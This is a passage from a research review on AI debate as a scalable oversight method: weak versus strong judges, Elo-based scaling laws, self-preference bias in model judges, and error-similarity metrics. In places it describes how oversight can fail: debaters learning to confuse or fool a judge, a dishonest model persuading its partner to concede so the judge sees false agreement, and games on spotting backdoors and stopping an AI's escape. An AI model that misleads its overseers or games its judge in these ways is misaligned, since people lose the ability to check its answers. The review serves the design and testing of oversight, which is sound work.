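|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Same developer, related research | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Different developer | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
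| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Same family, earlier model | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same model | Better | Worse |

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the exchange. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so its result doesn't test weak oversight. Kenton and colleagues regard the other two judges as the most informative, and conclude that debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

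Four judges are too few to establish an ideal gap, though the table might suggest one somewhere in the middle. The only significant gain is also modest evidence, because even if debate had no effect on any of the four judges, there would still be a fair chance of at least one comparison reaching p = 0.037 or lower. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally good judges overall, but only the one from outside the debaters' family gained significantly. That could be because it was unrelated to the debaters, or it could be chance, since p-values of 0.037 for one judge and 0.1 for the other don't show that debate affected the two differently.

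Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this because it couldn't recognise that the objection was sound. In the other 12 debates, on common misconceptions, half of the mistakes came from ambiguous questions, and a better judge might have made those mistakes too.

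Giving a weak judge up to six worked examples made no significant difference. Asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may replace the debaters' better reasoning with its own. Elasky and colleagues later advised choosing a judge that does its own checking, which doesn't fit easily with this, but both could be right if independent checking helps a judge that can do it well and harms one that can't. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their judges' training favoured answering questions directly, because developers test models that way, and that some training in judging debates would help.

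#### When the stronger model chooses its answer

In the results above, the experimenters assigned the answers to argue for. Kenton and colleagues then looked only at cases where the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions.

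A consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With a debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice, but it also rejected more right ones. Debate therefore didn't raise average accuracy. Accuracy was lower than with a consultant on the hidden-text tasks, and on the others it was about the same for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones.

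A strong model's own accuracy makes it hard for a weak judge to do better than simply accepting the model's answers. If the model answers 84% of questions correctly, then for every percentage point of accuracy that the judge loses through debate on those questions, it has to gain 5.25 points on the other 16% to keep overall accuracy the same (0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25). Someone who mainly wants to catch the strong model's mistakes might accept lower accuracy on the 84%, but someone who only wants the highest number of correct answers might do better to use the strong model's answers directly.

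#### Making the debaters stronger

The gap also widens if the judge stays the same and the debaters improve. Kenton and colleagues tested this by having debaters ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro compete before a fixed judge. They rated each debater by how often it persuaded the judge. Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts on the hidden-text tasks. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in strength, and the judge's accuracy also varied less. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer.

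So widening the gap with better debaters did no visible harm, but weaker judges were generally less accurate. Two pairings with the same gap could therefore produce quite different results if one had a more capable judge. However, these debaters were only prompted, and training them on the judge's verdicts would add the risk of judge hacking.

### Expressing the gap as a rating

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker model will succeed in overseeing a stronger one. They did this with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to turn wins and losses into a number for each player. They treated a debate as a game that the judge wins if it picks the right answer and the debaters win if it doesn't. Each model has one rating as a judge, J, and another as a debater, D. The judge's chance of success is

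P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. If the debaters' rating is 400 points higher, the chance falls to 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

These ratings apply only to the debate game. To measure a model's general capability, Engels and colleagues used its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. A 400-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 91% of the time. They plotted the game ratings against the Chatbot Arena ratings and fitted a line.

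In their model, the line relating an AI's general capability to its rating in a game can have three parts. Below some level of capability, the AI can't play the game at all and the rating is flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until the AI plays as well as anyone can, and then it is flat again. They checked this shape on a simple counting game in which perfect play is possible, and it fitted reasonably well. For each oversight game, they used the data to choose between simpler and more complex versions of the line.

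#### One point on the debate curve

For debate with a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7%. The formula can be turned round to find the difference in game ratings that would produce this figure in a single judgement:

J − D = 400 × log₁₀(0.517 / 0.483) ≈ 12

The judge would be 12 points ahead in the debate game despite being 400 points behind in general. Its estimated advantage is only 1.7 percentage points over a judge that picks a side at random, which would be right half the time.

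Engels and colleagues also studied three other games. At the same gap, the estimated success rates are 13.5% for finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting a backdoor in code and 9.4% for stopping an AI's escape in a simulated crisis. Debate looks far better, but a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates fall as the gap grows, and the estimate for debate levels off at around 50%.

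#### What the curve assumes

The prediction can only be as accurate as the lines relating each side's debate rating to its general capability. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general capability, while the debaters' rating stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues expected this because both debaters improve together and work against each other. If the debaters' line were perfectly flat, the general gap alone would be the wrong thing to measure, because adding 400 points to the debaters would change nothing, while taking 400 points from the judge could change a lot. The results were similar on QuALITY and a logic benchmark. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about encyclopaedia articles, the judge's line was also mostly flat, so a more capable judge was hardly any better.

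The formula also lets a judge's chance of success fall below the 50% it could get by tossing a coin. A judge whose game rating is 800 points below the debaters' is given a 1% chance. The formula is therefore least reliable for very weak judges, which matter most here. To make predictions for wider gaps, Engels and colleagues also assumed that the sloping lines never flatten out, and they used a general rating that reflects what people like in a chatbot as well as what it can do. Their work suggests that a more capable judge usually helps, but it doesn't establish 400 points as a limit for other tasks.

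#### Putting a model in between

Engels and colleagues use the same formula to ask whether adding a model of intermediate capability helps. In this setup, which they call nested scalable oversight, the weak judge would oversee the intermediate model, which would then oversee the strong one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. The 51.7% for debate is an estimate of the overall chance of success with the best number of steps. Two steps with a 72% chance each would give about the same result.

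Suppose the strong model is 500 points ahead of the judge in general capability and 300 points ahead in the game, and both game ratings rise one point for each point of general capability. Direct oversight would succeed 15% of the time. With one model halfway between, the overseer is only 50 points behind in the game at each step, so each step succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, each step succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time because the smaller gaps require more steps.

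The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that the first judge misses in the intermediate model could make the next step more likely to fail too. The study didn't test such a chain with real models, so the idea is worth trying but isn't yet a reason to accept a very weak first judge.

### Very weak judges on contested questions

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, with judges far weaker than the debaters and no hidden text. They took multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Four stronger models, in two pairs (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4; GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking), answered the questions independently. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 cases in which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini,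 from the same family as GPT-4o, and Gemma-3-4B, unrelated to all four models.

The judge worked under four conditions. In the first, it answered alone. In the second, it read a five-round debate in which each model defended its original answer. In the third, it read separate explanations from the two models, which hadn't seen each other's work. The fourth was the researchers' own method, disagreement resolution, in which the two models worked together to find the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. After each turn, each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and the judge then gave the final answer.

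The table gives each judge's accuracy, averaged over the three benchmarks and both pairs of models.

| Judge | Alone | Debate | Two separate consultants | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 51.7% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.3% | 46.8% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Both | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 30 points because it narrowed the judge's options. A judge working alone had to choose among all of them, while a judge reading a debate knew which two the stronger models had picked. Tossing a coin between those two would give 50%, so on average the arguments did not help these judges. The judges did better with two separate explanations, so the stronger models' reasoning could help them, but having the models argue over it seems to have made it less useful. Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive methods generally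 beat separate explanations, but by their own figures debate did so in only 4 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, judge and pair.

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, 8 of them by a statistically significant margin. Whether it beat separate consultants depended on the models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 it scored 67.6% against the consultants' 54.6%, but with GPT-4o and Claude it scored 56.5% against 59.3%. The GPT-4o and Claude pair had the most trouble on Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude alone was right on 63.6% of the contested questions but the judges scored under 40% after the discussion. GPT-4o changed its answer very readily, and Claude often gave up a correct answer on these questions.

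Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have been right on 64.6% of the questions on average, more than any method in the table. Someone who knew which model was better wouldn't have needed a judge. To remove the better model's advantage on contested questions, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions where each model was right about half the time. Averaged over the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution then scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%. Discussion between the models therefore seems to produce the right answer more often than relying on one of them, at least when neither is clearly better.

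It's less clear that the judge contributed anything. When the two models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The two judges also had almost the same accuracy. A method that works equally well with any judge is useful if good judges are scarce, but the judge is hardly overseeing the models.

#### Why a weak judge favours agreement

To explain the result, Jiang and colleagues offer a theorem that disagreement resolution gives more accurate verdicts than debate if the judge is weak enough and the two models are reasonably well calibrated. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right.

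The main idea needs only a little algebra. Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the two models still disagree. A debate always ends in disagreement, so the judge's accuracy after a debate is about q. In disagreement resolution, let T be the share of questions on which the models come to agree on the right answer, W the share on which they agree on the wrong one, and S the share on which they still disagree. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is about T + qS. Since T + W + S = 1, this is higher than q whenever

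T / (T + W) > q

Agreement is better than debate if the models' shared answers are right more often than the judge would be after hearing them argue. Suppose the models agree on 96 of 100 contested questions and are right on 60 of those, or 62.5%. A judge that picks correctly after 52% of debates should then rely on the agreement, while one that picks correctly after 75% should hear the debate. The theorem assumes that q falls to one half as the judge's ability falls to zero, so for a very weak judge, agreement is better even if the shared answers are right only a little more than half the time.

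The proof that good calibration ensures this has a gap. Its calibration score compares a model's confidence in the correct answer with whether the model chose that answer, so a model that gave the correct answer zero probability and chose the wrong one would get a perfect score. The proof avoids this problem if the score uses the model's confidence in its own choice and that confidence is at least 50%. Even then, it guarantees an advantage only when the average squared error of the models' confidence is below 1/16. In the experiments, "high" confidence counted as 0.75, so even a model that was always highly confident and always right would have had an error of exactly 1/16. The theorem makes the pattern easier to understand, but the evidence for the pattern comes from the experiments.

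#### The assumption of honest models

Both the theorem and the experiments assume that the two models are trying to find the right answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest.

That last point is debatable. In a debate, an honest model keeps objecting to the end, so the judge at least sees the objection. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model can win by persuading its partner to concede. The judge then sees two models in agreement, and in these experiments it almost always accepted what they agreed on. A judge that can't follow a debate offers little protection either, so both methods may fail. But researchers proposed debate for models they don't yet trust, and a method that relies on the models' cooperation doesn't solve the same problem.

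#### The reversal with stronger judges

Jiang and colleagues also added GPT-4 as a judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, and ranked the three judges on each benchmark by how well they answered alone. With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution was on average 6.3 points more accurate than debate. Debate was more accurate with the middle and strongest judges, by 3.7 and 2.8 points respectively.

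The inequality above would predict this, because q rises with the judge's ability and the models' agreement doesn't depend on the judge. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one pair of models and three benchmarks. The advantage of debate also didn't grow from the middle group to the strongest. The reversal is a good reason to compare the two methods again after changing the judge, but it doesn't show how capable a judge must be for debate to work better.

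### Setting the gap for a particular task

In the June update to their post, Elasky and colleagues similarly say that debate beats consultancy when the weak judge is above a capability threshold. That threshold can't be a solve rate, because Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest solve rate of their judges and still gained a great deal. The critic–judge gap was a better guide. Carro and colleagues used public leaderboards to confirm that their debaters were more capable than their judges, reasoning that leaderboards reflect a broad range of abilities, including persuasion. Such general benchmarks are useful for listing candidate judges but, like solve rates, they can't show whether a particular judge will recognise a sound objection on a particular task.

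A practical approach is to run the pilot test on three or four judges of increasing ability, using the same debaters and questions each time. The size of the gain is a poor basis for choosing between them, because a judge that starts badly has more room to improve. If debate raises one judge's accuracy from 55% to 68% and another's from 76% to 78%, the second is still the better judge, though a two-point gain may not be worth running a debate for.

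In a small sample, a particular gap in capability between judge and debaters can easily look ideal by chance. With 128 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a judge that scores three or four points above the others may well not be the best on the next set of questions.

It also helps to measure the judge's accuracy separately on questions where the stronger models disagree. If the judge picks the right side only about half the time on these, the arguments aren't helping it, however accurate it is on other questions. Longer debates are unlikely to change that, since Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. A more capable judge is the first thing to try. If none is available, two separate explanations may work better than a debate, as they did for Jiang and colleagues. Letting the models settle the answer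 between themselves makes sense only if there is an independent reason to trust them. In either case, the result should be more accurate than always accepting the better model's answer.

A developer who replaces the debaters with stronger models may not need to replace the judge. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Engels and colleagues, stronger debaters did little harm to the judge's accuracy and sometimes improved it. But most of those models are now several generations old, and all of them were prompted to debate rather than trained to win, so the pilot test is still worth repeating. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) is also worth consulting for anyone planning to let debaters argue without a fixed structure.

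## Judges as strong as the debaters, or stronger

If no weaker model can follow a debate, the next candidate is a judge as capable as the debaters. A developer might also choose such a judge from the start. It may want a model to improve its own answers when no stronger model is available to supervise. A team that needs labels for thousands of answers may find it cheapest to use the model it already runs. Or the only trusted model that is competent at the task may be as capable as the debaters.

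Experiments with a judge only as capable as the debaters can't show how oversight would work if the debaters knew more than the judge. Such a judge can often solve the problem alone, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the arguments helped. And if the developer worries that the debaters' model might mislead people on purpose, a copy of that model is no more trustworthy as a judge.

### Another model, or the debaters' own

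An equally capable judge can still correct the debaters if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second would solve about 16 of the 20 that the first gets wrong. A copy of the first would probably fail on most of those 20. Real pairs of models fall in between because their mistakes partly overlap.

There is little direct evidence on judges as strong as the debaters or stronger. Carro and colleagues had at least eight models judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2, one of the judges closest to the debaters in general capability, improved after reading the debates (p = 0.044). Most of the others showed no comparable gain, and with that many judges, one result with a p-value like this could well be chance.

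When the judge and the debaters are the same model, a debate can't bring in knowledge that the judge lacks. It can add computation, because the debaters work through the problem at length before the judge gives its verdict. It can also expose errors, because a model told to attack an answer may find a flaw that it would miss if it only had to give a verdict. Neither benefit requires a debate, though. The judge could reason for longer, look for flaws itself, or solve the problem several times and take the most common answer. Kenton et al. (2024) cite a finding by Huang et al. that debate did no better on reasoning problems than majority voting with the same number of responses. Voting is therefore a fairer baseline for a same-model debate than a single quick answer.

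In the 2024 experiments, when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself with no information hidden from it, even the quick answer was more accurate than debate, except on image questions, where the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11). Khan and colleagues had found much the same with same-model judges. The debates did use extra computation, because the debaters reasoned privately and chose the best of four drafts, although the judge answered without reasoning first. But one copy always had to defend the wrong answer, so about half of that computation went into making it convincing.

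A critic that is free to agree doesn't have this problem. But Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a critic that is a copy of the judge may have little or no advantage at this.

### Spotting a flaw and explaining it

The idea of a model checking its own work predates these experiments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, assess whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. Each model learned all of these tasks together, so the critic had the same knowledge as the summariser.

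The critiques helped people find problems in summaries. Labellers found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own summaries when they had critiques, up from 54% without them. In another test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them.

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model notices flaws that it can't explain. They had it write two answers to the same question and compared three ways of choosing one:

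- **Generation:** take either answer at random.
- **Discrimination:** take the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique:** have the model criticise both answers, and take the one whose critique a person finds less serious.

Suppose the chosen answer is right 60% of the time when it is picked at random, 72% when it is picked using the model's ratings, and 67% when it is picked using the model's critiques. The model can then tell good answers from bad ones, but its critiques don't fully reflect that ability, since using them gives accuracy 5 points lower than using its ratings.

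On summaries, the ratings led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap changed little as the models got larger. On simpler tasks, where a program could check the answers, the ratings did better on logic puzzles, and the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. The measure is rough, because a person checks the critiques, which gives them an advantage over the unchecked ratings. The ratings may also draw on clues that aren't flaws, such as the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor.

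This gap matters less to a same-model judge than to a person, because the judge already has the model's own sense of whether an answer is flawed, and a critique contains only the part of it that the model managed to put into words. Saunders and colleagues found that their larger models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries, but revising a summary several times without a critique and keeping the best version seemed to work better for a similar amount of computation.

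Later results on self-correction were mostly discouraging. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this research, found that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available, but that prompting a model to review its own answer often fails. Models seem to fail partly because they treat their own text differently. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in text from someone else, though the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. The average comes from models without special training in reasoning, so it may be too high for current models. Models noticed more of their own errors when they were made to begin the next sentence with "But" or "However".

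A judge normally receives the answer as outside text, so it may avoid this blind spot even without a debate. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a new session for this reason, though it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) supports the same precaution. In one of its experiments, models rated how harmful short stories were, and they were more lenient towards a story they had just written than towards the identical story attributed to another model.

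### A stronger judge and trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the first evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, was much more capable than the debaters, which were versions of Llama3-8B. The debaters' only advantage was that they could read and quote a short story that the judge couldn't see.

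Arnesen and colleagues first trained the debaters on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then had them debate themselves, with the judge's confidence as the reward. On 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only on transcripts. When they trained a single consultant the same way, it became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

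The table shows the judge's accuracy in four formats, averaged over different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing the case for both answers. One-round debates, in which the debaters did not reply to each other, were just as useful to the judge as longer ones. A weaker judge might get more out of replies. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge in the 2026 training experiments, an extra turn for the proposer helped more.

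Training also led the debaters to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. To test whether the models had learned to persuade only this judge, Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to an untrained GPT-4o. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across versions of the debater, compared with 0.51 for the consultant.

A judge that is hard to fool can reward debaters for bringing better evidence. Arnesen and colleagues' experiment can't show that a weak judge would do the same, because the 8-billion-parameter debater had little chance of producing an argument too difficult for the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. They acknowledge that hiding a text from the judge may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning ability, and that stronger debaters might learn to confuse the judge. A strong judge's failures are more informative than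 its successes, because if trained debaters can get wrong answers past it, a weaker judge is unlikely to be safe.

### The evidence that models favour their own text

A judge that shares the debaters' model may also suffer from self-preference, the tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between summaries of news articles without being told who wrote them. All three tended to prefer their own. Quality alone can't explain this. If GPT-4's summaries are better than GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, an unbiased GPT-4 should prefer its own 70% of the time and an unbiased GPT-3.5 should prefer its own 30% of the time, for a total of 100%. But for each pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%.

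The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 recognised its own with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 passed 90% after training on summaries of 500 articles. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when Panickssery and colleagues swapped the authors' names. The researchers caution that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

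Summaries have no answer key, so it's hard to tell how much of a model's preference for its own summaries is justified. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Most of the self-preference was justified. When only one of the two mathematics answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The corresponding figure for factual questions was 73%.

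Even that 86% isn't all favouritism. A judge that has made a mistake in solving a problem may find the same mistake convincing in anyone's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They kept the right answer but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, then calculated

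excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

If the judge is equally likely to pick either wrong answer, the excess is zero. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Questions | Picks its own worse answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 |
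| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions | 145 | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, subtracting the control left only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer significant. The remainder was larger for some of the bigger models and on open-ended tasks. For the open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues reused data from *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and had three unrelated models decide which answer was better. GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models' inferior summaries, which conflicts with the earlier finding on news summaries. However, this result is only as reliable as GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

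The two studies' findings also differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and least often when they had been specially trained to reason. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and made some Qwen models worse.

### Changing the judge instead of the author

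The control changed who wrote the wrong answers but kept the same judge, so it doesn't show how a different judge would have rated them. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers a 54% chance of winning. Only 20 percentage points of that depended on who wrote the answers, but all 54 matter if the judge is supposed to catch errors. A different judge might have avoided some of the other 34 points too. Testing this requires giving the same answers to different judges.

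*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges on answers to medical questions. Each judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and seven of the eight still did so without a scoring guide. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the authors' names is not much of a safeguard.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the standard. Nine models each wrote answers to 596 prompts and then scored all the answers. In simplified form, the analysis was

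judge's score = a + b × human score + c (only if the answer is the judge's own)

Here *a* accounts for the judge's general leniency, *b* for how closely it follows human opinion, and *c* for its self-preference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive *c*, two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, so it makes sense to test the particular model rather than assume every model is biased.

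Choosing a different model from the debaters' family as the judge may not prevent favoritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families, and no judge saw its own answers. Each judge still gave its family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave the same answers. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

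*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested the setup closest to a judge that accepts or rejects a single answer. Its judges decided whether an output met specific requirements that a program could check. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark the requirement as met if the output was their own. For instance, a judge that made this mistake on 20% of other models' failures would make it on more than 30% of its own.

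How much self-preference matters depends on the protocol. In a debate between two copies of the judge's model, that model wrote both sides, so authorship can't favour either, although the judge may still lean towards the answer it would have given. In proposer–critic debate, the judge rules on a single answer, so leniency towards it directly raises the false-positive rate. If the debaters are different models, self-preference can help one of them win. Kenton and colleagues suspected something like this in 2024, when Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general capability suggested.

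### When an equal judge is defensible

A judge as capable as the debaters is a reasonable choice if the aim is better answers or cheaper labels, nobody suspects the model of misleading people on purpose, and a sample of known answers is available to check the judge's verdicts. If the judge is the same model as the debaters, it should work in a new session and should not be told that it wrote the answer. The debate is worth running only if it beats the same model reasoning alone, or voting over several of its own answers, with the same amount of computation.

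If an equally accurate model from elsewhere is available, a crossed test can show which of the two to use. Both models judge wrong answers from each of them, as in these invented results:

| | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 44 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| Judge B accepts | 28 of 80 | 42 of 80 |

A accepts 55% of its own wrong answers, while B accepts only 35% of them. B is 15 points more lenient than A on B's wrong answers. On average, each model is 17.5 points more lenient towards its own mistakes than the other model is, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Each should therefore judge the other's answers, as long as it doesn't also reject many more of the right ones. If A had been more lenient than B towards both models' wrong answers, the problem would be general leniency, and a stricter prompt might be enough to fix it.

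When the debaters' own model is the only judge available, Chen and colleagues suggest concentrating human review on the kinds of task the model often gets wrong, because it is most likely to defend a mistake there.

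## Measuring how similar a judge is to the models it judges

A judge from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the models it judges. Knowing the developer gives a rough idea of whether it does, but it is better to have the judge and the other models answer the same questions and compare their mistakes.

### What a family name leaves out

Models from one developer can behave quite differently. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured traits such as formatting and flattery in Claude, GPT and Gemini models released over about a year. The use of bold and italics varied within families as well as between them, while the three families came to compliment users about equally often. Even two models with almost the same name can differ. The version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena was more verbose and enthusiastic than the one Meta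 released to the public. It scored 0.97 for verbosity and 0.95 for enthusiasm, on a scale where 1 means that one model shows more of the trait in every comparison.

These are differences in style, and models that write differently can still make the same mistakes. A developer may also train a model on the output of a rival's model, which makes the two alike even though they belong to different families. Within a family, a small model gets many questions wrong that a large one gets right. Knowing which families two models come from is therefore no substitute for comparing their answers.

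### Error consistency

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so their agreement rate alone isn't enough to measure how similar they are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If each is right half the time, the figure is 50%.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. The overlap expected by chance depends on their accuracies, a₁ and a₂:

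c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 0 if the models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. A negative value means they fail together less often than chance would predict.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Both are right on 70, both are wrong on 10, and only one is right on the other 20. The observed overlap is 0.80 and the chance overlap is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

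This leaves out whether the models chose the same wrong option on the 10 questions both missed. That matters because a judge with a different wrong answer at least has a reason to doubt the proposer's.

### CAPA

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues developed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to make this distinction. In its simplest form, the observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models choose the same option. The chance agreement assumes that each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With n options per question, it is

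chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

and

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models above chose the same wrong option on 5 of the 10 questions that both missed, they agree on 75 of the 100. Their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or 0.653, so CAPA is 0.097 / 0.347, or about 0.28. The table shows how CAPA changes with the number of identical mistakes, while error consistency stays the same.

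| Same wrong option chosen | Agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| On none of the 10 questions | 70% | 0.375 | 0.13 |
| On 5 | 75% | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| On all 10 | 80% | 0.375 | 0.42 |

For each question, the full version multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the results. The sum is how often the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its probabilities. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the agreement is 0.54 + 0.04, or 0.58. The formula for chance agreement uses the average probability that each model gives to the correct option instead of the model's accuracy.

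Scores from the two versions aren't comparable and can differ widely, because the full version also depends on confidence. For example, suppose a model is right on 80% of four-option questions and always gives its chosen option a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. Compared with an exact copy of itself, it scores 1 on the simple version, which counts only the chosen options, but about 0.21 on the full version, which uses the probabilities. For choosing a judge, the simple version is usually easier to interpret, and it also works with models whose developers don't reveal their probabilities.

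### Using CAPA on a real task

A positive score doesn't prove that two models have anything in common, because even unrelated models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Suppose two models always get half of the questions right, and each has an independent 60% chance of getting each of the other questions right. Both are 80% accurate overall, and their CAPA is about 0.15. It therefore makes sense to score several candidate judges against the proposer on the same questions, and to compare those scores with each other rather than with zero.

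CAPA scores are imprecise when they are based on few questions. For the two models with a CAPA of 0.28, the margin of error would be about 0.18 with 100 questions and 0.06 with 1,000.

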